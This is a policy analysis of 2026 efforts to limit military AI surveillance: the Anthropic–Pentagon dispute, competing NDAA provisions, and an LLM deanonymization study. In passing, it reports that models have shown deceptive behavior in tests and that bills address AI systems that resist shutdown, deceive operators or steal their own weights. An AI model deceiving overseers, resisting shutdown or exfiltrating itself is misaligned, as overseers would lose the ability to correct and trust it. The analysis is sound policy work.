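Two briefs filed in D.C. came close to counting as contributions from frontier-risk groups. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote one with the Institute for Progress, the AI policy group Fathom and several writers on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology filed the other with former defense secretary Leon Panetta. On a strict reading, neither brief counts, because these organizations work on technology policy or security in general.

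Timing was an obstacle at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) let organizations file on the preliminary injunction without asking permission, but those supporting Anthropic had only until March 13, four days after the company sued. Groups with litigators on staff have an advantage when deadlines are that short. Still, the Foundation for American Innovation submitted its D.C. brief on March 12. The next round in D.C. was due April 22, which left six weeks to find a lawyer.

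On April 8, the D.C. judges told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, a question that suited a technical group. Anthropic's staff had explained in California that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that the company could not access it. An independent group could have confirmed this and explained what testing can reveal about a new model before the Pentagon installs it.

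An honest answer from frontier-risk groups might have hurt Anthropic. These groups have long warned that developers do not fully understand their models and that tests may miss hidden behavior, and the Pentagon's remaining argument relied on this uncertainty. The groups could have said in a careful brief that the risk was real but applied to every supplier, which would have supported testing all of them instead of excluding one. Lin reached much the same view without such help, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals.

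Amodei's technical worry about surveillance was a more promising subject. A group could have given models invented records and a narrow task, such as finding one foreign suspect's contacts, then measured how much unrelated information about Americans the models gathered. Neither the surveillance lawyers nor the employees seem to have offered the courts such an experiment. But judges reviewing an agency's decision look mainly at the evidence the agency had at the time, so the results might have been more useful to Congress.

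A frontier-risk group also had reason to urge the judges to protect Anthropic from retaliation without deciding whether model outputs are speech. Digital-rights groups were unlikely to make that request, since EFF had argued the opposite. Such a brief would have done more for the frontier-risk group's own interest in future AI laws than for surveillance reform.

None of these briefs would likely have changed the results. Anthropic won in California on evidence that the government barely contested. In D.C. it lost by one vote, so persuading one judge would have been enough, but the majority thought that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. A technical brief might still have been worth a few weeks of work by one researcher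 and a volunteer lawyer, but starting a large legal program for this case would not have been worthwhile.

### Who could refuse, and what refusal achieves

Anthropic could influence the Pentagon because the Pentagon wanted Claude, which Hegseth told Amodei had "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic put its $200 million agreement at risk by refusing the new clause, and it later estimated that the government's wider penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A nonprofit that sends a letter risks no comparable loss, and the Pentagon would lose nothing if the nonprofit withdrew it.

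Refusal can also bring in business. The D.C. judges noted that Amodei had told his staff the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. These gains make the refusal weaker evidence of sacrifice, but they may encourage other companies to set similar limits by showing that customers can reward companies that do.

How much surveillance a refusal prevents depends on whether other companies would help instead. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Suppose three companies make models good enough for a surveillance program, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing to help. The chance that all three refuse is 12.5 percent. It rises to only 25 percent if one company becomes certain to refuse, and to 50 percent if employees then make a second company certain to refuse.

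In practice, companies' decisions affect one another. When one company refuses to sell, a rival may become more willing to refuse too, or more eager to sell in its place. The punishment of Anthropic probably pushed some companies toward selling, as the trade associations' brief suggests. The Pentagon could also use a model whose weights anyone can download, if it accepted somewhat lower quality. One company's refusal may therefore delay a program or make it more expensive without stopping it.

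Employees have a different kind of leverage, because AI companies compete hard for skilled staff. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Google later decided not to renew that contract. The OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic were far fewer, and their brief did not commit them to resigning or refusing work. But they could press for better surveillance terms from inside their companies, which no outside group can do.

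A nonprofit could still make refusal more effective by publishing a model surveillance clause that defines the forbidden uses, covers purchased data and requires independent inspection of logs. If several suppliers insisted on the same clause, the Pentagon would find it harder to replace one with another. Rival companies might face competition-law problems if they negotiated a common position, so an outside organization would be a better author. Drafting the clause would require lawyers who know surveillance and researchers who know what inspectors can learn from an AI system's logs, and a frontier-risk group could supply the researchers.

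### Credit for making it a national issue

The AI safety community had ties to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but they may not be enough to credit it with making military surveillance of Americans a national issue in 2026. Anthropic's leaders come from that community, broadly defined, and the company told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which they had founded it. In January, Amodei had published a long essay warning against AI abuses by democratic governments. Hegseth plainly saw a connection too, since he attacked the company for its "rhetoric of 'effective altruism'".

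Without Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon would have gotten its clause and reporters would have had little to write about. But the government's reaction probably did more than the refusal to make the story national. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If Hegseth had accepted, the story might have stayed in the business pages. Instead, the president denounced the company and banned it from the whole federal government.

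Digital-rights groups had been warning about data brokers and mass surveillance for years, and they could immediately explain why "all lawful uses" was such a broad permission. The dispute gave them a vivid new example and a much larger audience. When members of Congress responded with bills to limit military surveillance, they could draw on reforms that these groups had already developed.

Frontier-risk groups deserve very little of the credit. In Lin's account, Anthropic's executives negotiated with Pentagon officials, and no nonprofit took part. Three frontier-risk groups signed the March 19 coalition letter, but that was three weeks after Hegseth's announcement. The timing suggests that the dispute drew them further into surveillance policy. The Alliance for Secure AI is a partial exception, since its communications director had already criticized Palantir in 2025.

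Catastrophic-risk groups may also have had an earlier, less visible influence. Some people at Anthropic may have first taken AI risk seriously because of a nonprofit's research, courses or conferences. If so, these groups helped create a company that was willing to refuse the Pentagon. Tracing that influence would require knowing who persuaded whom, and what those people would have done otherwise. Many of them might have reached the same views through academic work or each other.

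A donor in 2026 should be especially careful with this argument. Even if a nonprofit's courses in 2018 helped shape Anthropic's leadership, a donation to the nonprofit's lobbying today would pay for something quite different. A donor who wants more companies to refuse could ask what the group is doing now for employees at OpenAI and Google, and whether any of those employees have used its help.

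## Limits on military AI surveillance in the 2027 defense bill

After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance, several members of Congress tried to write into law the kind of limit that the company had put in its contract. A law would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied its AI. The obvious bill to use was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, which Congress was about to draft.

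Such a law would apply to analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) as well as to the armed forces, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The NSA does much of the collection under Section 702. The limits would not apply to the FBI or ICE.

### Three Senate versions of a ban

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". Officials would need a lawful reason for looking at each person, so they could not run an AI system over a whole city's data and look for reasons afterward. The rule would cover data from any source, including purchased data. But a "legal basis" could be much less than a warrant. In its summary of the bill, Slotkin's office describes the clause as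 reinforcing protections that already exist in the Constitution and FISA.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, was more specific. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, lists six purposes for which the Pentagon could not use AI to gather or analyze information about an American in the United States:

- working out who someone is by matching datasets
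- tracking someone or mapping their routines
- mapping their contacts and associations
- giving them a risk or threat score
- keeping a dossier, watchlist entry or similar file on them
- selecting them for investigation or other official attention, unless federal law expressly authorizes it and officials have documented a lawful reason

The bill covers using AI to "ingest" or "correlate" information as well as to query it, which would settle much of the uncertainty about AI systems that search without being given a name.

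*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use Of Artificial* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes the exceptions as narrow. One lets the Pentagon use AI to protect its people and bases, or for counterintelligence, but only against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". Another permits cybersecurity work without requiring such a threat, so it could justify monitoring many people's behavior on military networks. A third applies when the person consents.

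Even under an exception, the Pentagon could not use AI against people solely because of protected speech or protest. It also could not analyze purchased, public or hacked data for the "primary purpose" of getting around legal protections. An official who bought data because it was convenient could say evasion was not the primary purpose.

Any permitted analysis of this kind would need a senior official's written approval, prior testing, and logs that investigators could use later. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, pointed out in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that the approving official could be Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

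Gillibrand's bill is more detailed than Slotkin's but protects fewer people. It covers "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, while Slotkin's covers anyone in the country, including foreign students, whom Gillibrand's leaves out.

### An exception for anything lawful

The third version, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, came from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of the defense appropriations subcommittee and Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee. It starts out stricter than the others. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

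Read literally, this bans AI surveillance only when the surveillance is already illegal. That is close to the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused to sign. Judges generally try not to read a law in a way that makes it pointless, so a court might find a stricter meaning in the warrant requirement. But Pentagon lawyers would be the first to decide what the text allows, and a person who never learns of the surveillance cannot challenge it. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo about the bill described it as prohibiting military AI "for mass surveillance of persons inside the United States", which suggests a much stricter rule than the text contains.

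The Coons-Reed bill also requires the Pentagon's privacy director to conduct privacy impact assessments for higher-risk AI, including any system that uses records protected by the Privacy Act, the main law on the government's files about people. The bill does not require the director to publish the results, and it does not let the director stop a system that fails.

Some systems might avoid assessment. The bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the subsection that contains the assessments. The drafters may have been thinking of cargo drones, but the exemption arguably also covers AI agents that search databases on their own, and those agents need a privacy review.

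The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on June 10, and its Republican majority accepted provisions that mostly follow the Coons-Reed bill, Xiaodon Liang reports in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Liang judged the committee's text less specific in its protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. About a week before the committee finished, Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her own bill to go into the draft. She took its inclusion as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The committee may have needed the vaguer wording to reach that agreement.

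### Surveillance and loss of control in one amendment

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, addressed the concerns of both kinds of organization in a single House amendment. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Pentagon to review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from advanced AI, including domestic surveillance and AI systems that resist being shut down.

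The amendment would also cut off funding for four kinds of AI:

- systems used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, or that would break existing privacy rules
- advanced systems that the defense secretary finds to be an unacceptable risk to human control
- systems that would enable the autonomous release of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- advanced systems that could improve themselves, copy themselves, deceive their operators or attack critical infrastructure without human authorization

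The surveillance ban applies to AI of any size, so it would cover an old face-recognition program as well as a new language model. Much of the rest of the amendment applies only to "advanced" systems, which it defines partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The amendment also does not restrict lawful foreign intelligence, which would probably protect much of the NSA's work under Section 702.

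Combining the two subjects could bring together legislators who care about different dangers, but it also makes the surveillance ban depend on a much more ambitious restriction on AI. The fourth category includes any advanced system that "demonstrates the capability" to deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not the deception works. Researchers have seen deceptive behavior in tests of several leading models, so a strict reading might bar the Pentagon from using most of the best available AI. A Republican who wanted to protect Americans' location data could reasonably have voted against the entire proposal.

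It is unclear whether Foushee's amendment reached a vote, and there is no sign that the House adopted it. The House Rules Committee, which listed it as number 1143, decides which amendments members may vote on.

### How the four texts would treat the same search

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone-location records from the area around an army base. It then asks an AI system to list the regular visitors and work out where they live and whom they meet.

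| Text | Whom it protects | Would it allow the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Anyone in the US | No, unless the office has a legal reason for examining each person |
| Gillibrand | Americans in the US | No, unless an exception applies, such as a specific threat to the base |
| Coons-Reed | Anyone in the US | Probably, if Pentagon lawyers consider it lawful |
| Foushee | Anyone in the US, and Americans abroad | Perhaps, if police could do the same without a warrant |

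The last two answers depend on the data broker loophole. A rule that refers back to existing law leaves the loophole open, even if it opens with a firm ban on surveillance.

### What the AI groups asked for

On June 3, a day before the House Armed Services Committee debated its draft, the AI policy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is entirely about lethal force and does not mention surveillance. The groups ask Congress to require that a human operator approve each target, with enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment".

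The omission came despite both groups' interest in surveillance. The Alliance had signed the March letter on Section 702, and ARI had joined other letters on the subject. ARI had also polled voters about AI and government surveillance, and in *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department*, Rocco reports that the poll found "overwhelming concerns" about both surveillance and autonomous weapons. But in the same statement, ARI asked for more AI talent, clearer testing standards and more human oversight of weapons.

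ARI came closest to addressing surveillance after the Senate draft appeared. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the privacy assessments. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised the bill for "recognizing the need to assess privacy risks" and called its provisions initial steps. The statement contains no criticism of the surveillance clause, although a comparison with Gillibrand's bill would have shown that the clause was much weaker.

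The groups had good reasons to concentrate on weapons. Vice President JD Vance had just told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make decisions over life and death, and the letter quoted him. Carson is a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, directed AI policy at the Pentagon, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*. A short letter from people with those backgrounds that quoted a Republican vice president might have lost some of its appeal if it had also reopened the Anthropic dispute.

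Limits on AI weapons also seemed to attract Republican sponsors more easily than limits on surveillance. In July, two Democrats and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a House bill on human control of AI weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for five years. The main surveillance proposals for the defense bill came from Democrats. But Republicans such as Mike Lee and Warren Davidson were already leading efforts to reform Section 702, so a stronger surveillance clause might still have passed.

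The groups' weapons letter probably had little effect either. The House committee approved its bill the next day, and ARI complained afterward that the House text lacked stronger human oversight. The Senate committee did adopt stronger oversight provisions, but they largely followed a bill that Coons and Reed must have been drafting before the letter arrived. The subject was also already getting attention, since arms-control specialists, humanitarian groups and Pope Leo XIV had all been calling for human control of weapons.

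### What digital-rights and oversight groups asked for

Civil-liberties groups did not focus on the clause either. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026), a letter sent to the House committee on June 2, is mostly about killings and other harm to civilians in Iran, Venezuela, Yemen and the Caribbean. In a section on generative AI, Amnesty asks Congress to prohibit the military from using standalone generative AI "based on invasive mass data collection" that threatens the privacy of people in the United States.

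That demand is broader than any of the bills but addresses a different problem. Amnesty objects to companies training their models on personal information copied from the internet. Since nearly all leading models depend on such data, Congress was very unlikely to agree. A ban would still let the Pentagon track people with a model trained on licensed text.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which had helped convene the March letter on Section 702, had eight priorities for the defense bill, including weapons costs, the military's right to repair its own equipment, and conflicts of interest (POGO 2026). None concerned AI surveillance. POGO chose them in February, when the Anthropic dispute was just becoming public, but it was still tracking the same eight in its September update.

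The ACLU had been promoting a bill since March to bar the whole government from buying data. This would do more than a ban on military purchases, because it would also stop the FBI and ICE. But it would not limit what the Pentagon's AI may do with data the Pentagon had collected lawfully. By November, EFF, Demand Progress and their allies were trying to keep a Section 702 renewal out of the defense bill, which was probably more urgent than improving a clause already in it.

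### Whether anyone filled the gap

The surveillance clause seems to have escaped full scrutiny because it involves both privacy law and AI engineering. A privacy lawyer would see at once that an exception for lawful activity removes most of the protection. Someone who builds AI systems would be more likely to notice that the exemption for autonomous systems might cover an agent that searches data. Washington had experts in both fields, but there is no public sign that they worked together on the clause. The clearest published warning came from a third field, arms control, in one sentence of Liang's article.

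Frontier-risk groups did not publicly fill the gap. They focused on weapons and other AI subjects instead, though they may have contributed privately. Gillibrand's bill would require AI contractors to report deceptive behavior, automated research toward more powerful AI, and attempts by models to steal their own weights, the numerical files that contain a model's abilities. Frontier-risk groups often raise these concerns. If one of these groups helped write the bill, it may deserve some credit for the detailed surveillance section too. But Gillibrand's announcement names no outside organization, and her staff could have taken the ideas from published research or state laws.

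Surveillance had also been missing from the AI agenda for earlier defense bills. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, picked out five notable AI provisions in the previous year's NDAA. They included a committee on the future of AI and a system for assessing models, but nothing on domestic surveillance. The table of contents in this year's Senate draft, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists sections on security standards for AI agents, insider threats at AI companies, and biosecurity requirements for the models that the Pentagon buys. A small frontier-risk group could easily spend its whole year on those sections.

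Far fewer groups were therefore working on this issue than on Section 702, where 133 organizations signed a single letter. A one-page memo comparing the Coons-Reed exception with Gillibrand's list would have been more useful to the committee's staff than another signature on that letter. A privacy lawyer and an AI researcher might have written it in a few days. The committee made its decision about three months after Slotkin's bill, but only a few days after the Coons-Reed text became public.

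Less competition did not make success likely. The committee's members could already read Gillibrand's bill, and she sits on the committee. A memo would not have persuaded Republicans if they rejected her wording because they wanted the Pentagon to keep its freedom, but it would have mattered more if the senators had not noticed how much the exception allowed. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which was the case, but a frontier-risk group could have tried to find out with a few days' work. It would have had less reason to give up its work on biosecurity or model testing for a long campaign about this one clause.

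### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate never debated its own version, because a July 14 motion to take it up received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Negotiators therefore had to work from the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's draft. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing those two versions in mid-October, and Congress had not finished the bill in early December.

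The negotiators could still strengthen the surveillance clause by deleting its exception for lawful activity or adopting Gillibrand's list, or they could drop the clause altogether. ARI's summary of the House draft mentions no limit on surveillance, so that draft may have no similar clause, which would make this one easier to drop. If the exception is still in the text, dropping the clause would change little, and losing the privacy assessments would matter more.

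## Research on how language models identify people

Most of the surveillance campaigns of 2026 relied on the claim that AI can identify people from scattered pieces of data. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested part of that claim in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026) by measuring how often large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could connect a pseudonymous online account to its owner or to the owner's other accounts. The lead author worked on the study as a fellow of an AI safety training program, so the study is a good test of whether the AI safety community supplies knowledge that digital-rights groups lack.

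### The authors and their funding

Simon Lermen was a fellow at MATS, which trains researchers in AI alignment, governance and security. MATS lists the paper by Lermen and colleagues among its fellows' work. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, directed the research and ran the main experiments. The ETH Zurich authors included Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, a professor who specializes in machine learning security. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, advised on the research.

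MATS fits the definition of a frontier-risk group fairly well, although it trains people rather than lobbying. Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The same funder had supported Tramèr's other work. It gave Stanford $100,000 for security research by Tramèr, then a doctoral student, and his supervisor, because it expected such research to be important for AI safety. It later recommended $130,000 for his group at ETH Zurich to test whether AI agents can defeat published security defenses.

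The deanonymization paper names no funder. AI safety money clearly helped the careers of two of its authors, but it is unknown how much of this study that money paid for.

Lermen chose the subject partly because of surveillance. In a blog post also titled *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen wrote that AI surveillance poses some of the most concrete near-term harms from AI.

### What the experiments found

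Researchers cannot check a guess about an anonymous account, and exposing its owner would be unethical, so the team mostly used accounts whose owners it already knew. It collected 987 LinkedIn profiles of people who had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. It then removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the models had to find each person's account among about 89,000. In two other tests, the team split each Reddit user's history in two, by discussion community in one test and by date in the other, and had the models match the halves.

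The models turned each person's writing into a description, looked for similar descriptions, and compared the most promising pairs more closely. They could decline to guess. The team did not release its code or data, because others could have used them to identify people who really are anonymous.

The results have to be read as pairs of numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. A cautious system guesses less often, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

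At 99 percent precision, the best version found 45.1 percent of the people in the LinkedIn test, or about 445 of the 987, with four or five wrong guesses. At 90 percent precision, it found 54.2 percent, with about 60 wrong guesses. For comparison, the team adapted a well-known attack from 2008, which found one person. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used the original attack to match supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews.

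The models' success depended heavily on how much people had revealed. Using only Reddit users' opinions of films, the models found 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision. They found 3.1 percent of users who had discussed just one film in both halves of their history, and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. Using everything people had written before and after a one-year gap, they found about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

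The team also ran one test on real anonymized people, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with the names removed. An AI agent with internet access identified 9 of 125. The researchers checked those matches by hand because no answer key exists.

Some of these figures may overstate the models' ability. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably reveal more about themselves than people who are trying to hide, even after the obvious clues are removed. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. But the team used models from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

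The bigger limitation for surveillance policy is that the study used public writing, not the purchased location records or messages collected under Section 702 that Congress was debating.

### False matches in a large search

In the main tests, every person had a true match in the pool. An agency looking for a few people among many would face a harder problem. For example, it might compare 100,000 accounts with a watchlist when only ten of them belong to people on the list. A system that finds half of those ten and wrongly matches one in a thousand of the other accounts would produce five correct matches and about 100 wrong ones.

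Lermen and colleagues reported that even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct.

Their test was too small to establish this. When true matches are that rare, 90 percent precision allows only about one wrong match per million people, and the test included just 5,000 people who had no true match. The estimate must therefore come from a setting that produced no wrong matches among those 5,000. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, more than 98 percent of the system's matches would be wrong.

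The paper is therefore strong evidence that LLMs can find many people in a pool known to include them, but weak evidence about how many innocent people a government search would flag. Civil-liberties lawyers need to know both, because effective surveillance threatens privacy and mistaken matches can send investigators after the wrong person.

### Whether academics would have found the same thing

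University researchers were already close to the MATS paper's main finding. Robin Staab and colleagues had shown by 2024 that LLMs could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary writing. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues reported 85 to 92 percent accuracy in extracting personal details from pseudonymous accounts, but still searched for the owners by hand. In January 2026, a month before the MATS paper, Tianshi Li used an AI agent to identify 6 of 24 scientists in the same Anthropic interviews.

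The MATS paper added scale and better measurement. But Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich had the skills to do this without a MATS fellow, and the subject was attracting attention, so a similar paper would probably have appeared within a year. If so, MATS only made the result available some months sooner, perhaps with more emphasis on surveillance.

Academics have also produced evidence that bears more directly on the data broker loophole. For *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues bought datasets from several data brokers to test the industry's claim that such data is anonymous, and concluded that it is not. A senator who wants to stop the FBI from buying data may find that study more useful than one about forum posts.

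Research on defenses looks more neglected. Barez and colleagues argue that mainstream machine-learning research gives only limited attention to technical safeguards against surveillance. Among other things, they propose an audit log that applies zero-knowledge proofs to each use of an AI system. Garfinkel had also suggested using zero-knowledge proofs. A frontier-risk funder would probably add more by funding work on defenses than by funding another demonstration that LLMs can identify people.

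### Who cited the paper

The paper reached Congress through the letters on Section 702 from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies. The copy of the June 18 House letter from Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites the paper once, in a footnote supporting the statement that AI can "compress in seconds what would take a human investigator hours".

That was an exaggeration. According to the abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the agent took minutes per target. The letter also left out the paper's most useful numbers, including 45 percent recall at 99 percent precision. Without the footnote, the groups would have made the same argument and asked for the same two reforms.

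ARI most likely supplied the citation, since it follows AI research closely and Rocco announced the letters on its behalf. But the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and EPIC also signed them, and either could have found the paper. The paper had received press coverage, including CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*.

Other advocates made similar claims without relying on the paper. Demand Progress's March 19 letter relied on news reports and a YouGov poll in which 80 percent of Americans said the government should get a warrant before buying sensitive data. The brief attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) described how an agency might buy the movements of thousands of phones without names, then use AI to connect the phones to people. The lawyers filed the brief only about three weeks after the paper came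 out, so they may not have known about the paper.

There is no public sign that a court or a member of Congress relied on the paper. In a Senate speech on April 16, a senator argued for closing the data broker loophole using a different kind of evidence (Congressional Record, 2026). The senator pointed out that the surveillance court had found major compliance problems with Section 702 in March, and that the administration was reportedly appealing the ruling instead of fixing the problems.

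Research on identification has mattered more in at least one earlier case. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police program that photographed the city from planes. One of the government's main defenses was that the program did not identify anyone, because each person was only a dot in the images. In rejecting this defense, the judges cited a study showing that identity is easy to deduce from a few points of someone's movements. They also cited common sense and a decade of other authority, so they might have reached the same conclusion without the study.

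The MATS paper could become similarly important if an agency defends an AI program by saying the data contains no names. So far, advocates have mostly needed to persuade Congress that AI makes surveillance more powerful, and few lawmakers seem to doubt that.

### EFF's statement to Congress

EFF already has considerable technical knowledge of AI. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026) presented EFF's views to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4. It describes how an LLM could infer that someone belongs to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their responses to its social media posts and their phone's location during services.

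Guariglia also warned that officials may approve an AI system's conclusions without checking them. He did not cite the deanonymization paper or give an error rate for AI identification. The watchlist example above would have made his warning easier to grasp, because an official who approved all 105 matches would be wrong about 100 people.

EFF's knowledge of software security was more distinctive. Guariglia explained that AI makes finding software flaws cheaper, so different people will find the same flaw more often. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to spy therefore has less time before an enemy finds it too. He concluded that the government should disclose flaws and help fix them. He also recommended faster security updates and programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

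EFF's technologists also study the data trade. The ACLU and CDT brief cites a 2022 investigation by EFF's Bennett Cyphers into X-Mode, a company that paid app developers to include its tracking code. The apps included a popular Muslim prayer app, and X-Mode sold the location data to US military customers. EFF has done similar work on police technology, including an analysis of license-plate data. A frontier-risk group that gave EFF a general briefing on LLMs would mostly repeat what EFF's staff already know.

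A specialist in testing models could still help, but EFF and frontier-risk groups disagree about AI regulation. EFF told the subcommittee that limits on which models companies may release are "neither appropriate nor necessary", while many people in AI safety want the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. The two sides could work together on measuring false matches without resolving this disagreement, though a joint statement on general AI policy would be difficult.

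### Four kinds of knowledge

The expertise that surveillance campaigns need comes in several forms, and no single organization is strong in all of them.

| Knowledge | Who has it now | Who could pay for more |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | University labs, AI companies, AI safety researchers | Frontier-risk funders; digital-rights groups could commission single studies |
| How agencies use them | Agencies and their contractors; digital-rights groups and journalists know part of it | Donors to records requests, lawsuits and investigations |
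| What the law permits | Government lawyers and specialists at the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and the Brennan Center | Digital-rights groups, which already employ them |
| How to draft a rule | Legislative staff, state attorneys general, experienced advocates | Either kind of organization, if it brings in the others |

Frontier-risk groups have the clearest advantage in knowing what models can do, because they can reach AI researchers through programs like MATS. Company employees also know a great deal about this, as OpenAI and Google staff showed when they supported Anthropic in court.

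Digital-rights groups could also fund some of this research themselves. The $130,000 grant to Tramèr's group is a rough guide to what a technical study costs. That amount is about half a percent of EFF's annual spending and 5 percent of EPIC's program spending in 2023. For EFF, finding a researcher who has the time and knows which question to ask may be harder than paying for the study.

Knowledge of how agencies behave is harder to acquire. In June, EPIC and its allies told Congress that the FBI had evaded the 2024 rules by searching for Americans with an "advanced filter function" and treating those searches as exempt. An agency could make the same argument about an AI system that searches without being given a name. Someone who had followed the FBI for years would expect that argument, which would be unlikely to occur to someone who knew only what models can do.

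Digital-rights groups learn such things slowly, through lawsuits, official records and news reports. The ACLU and CDT brief cites a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. Under the agency's policy, staff needed only internal approval to search it. A frontier-risk group could hire an experienced records lawyer, but the lawyer would probably come from one of the organizations already doing this work.

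Legal knowledge is just as concentrated. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their models on classified networks. Understanding what that phrase allows requires knowing how intelligence agencies interpret the Constitution and their own manuals. About half of the argument in the ACLU and CDT brief is about such questions.

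State attorneys general, as well as AI groups, have tried to draft a rule. In March, California's attorney general and a coalition of 17 attorneys general asked Congress to require the deletion of unlawfully collected information and "related AI models", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (2026). Their request goes further than the March coalition letter.

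The word "related" would need a careful definition. An agency might train one model on illegally obtained messages, then use that model's answers to train a second model without training it on the messages directly. An AI researcher could explain what the second model might have learned from the first. A lawyer would then have to write a definition that covers the second model without forcing the agency to delete every model it owns.

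A rule on error rates would need the same partnership. If officials want to investigate someone because an AI system matched that person to an account, Congress could require them to report how often such matches are wrong in searches of the same size. Researchers would have to design a test of the error rate that includes far more than 5,000 people with no true match. Lawyers would have to decide how reliable a match must be before a judge may treat it as grounds for a warrant. Neither the June letter nor EFF's statement proposed such a rule. A frontier-risk group could offer to pay for the test.

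## Face recognition and license-plate readers: campaigns led by others

Much of the surveillance that city councils debate uses older and simpler AI than the language models frontier-risk groups study. A license-plate reader only has to recognize a few characters, and police were using face recognition long before chatbots. Digital-rights groups and local volunteers lead the campaigns against both technologies. In the United States, frontier-risk groups take almost no part in them.

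### Flock's license-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies police with roadside cameras that photograph every passing car and upload its plate, make and color to a database, along with the time and location. Most agencies share their data widely, so an officer in one town can often search thousands of other camera networks. The officer types in a reason for each search, and the system logs it.

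EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches in connection with protests, and police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Officers often entered only the word "protest" as the reason. Some were investigating threats against marchers, so the number of protest-related searches does not measure abuse. But about 20 percent of all the searches listed a reason as vague as "investigation", so there may have been more searches about protests.

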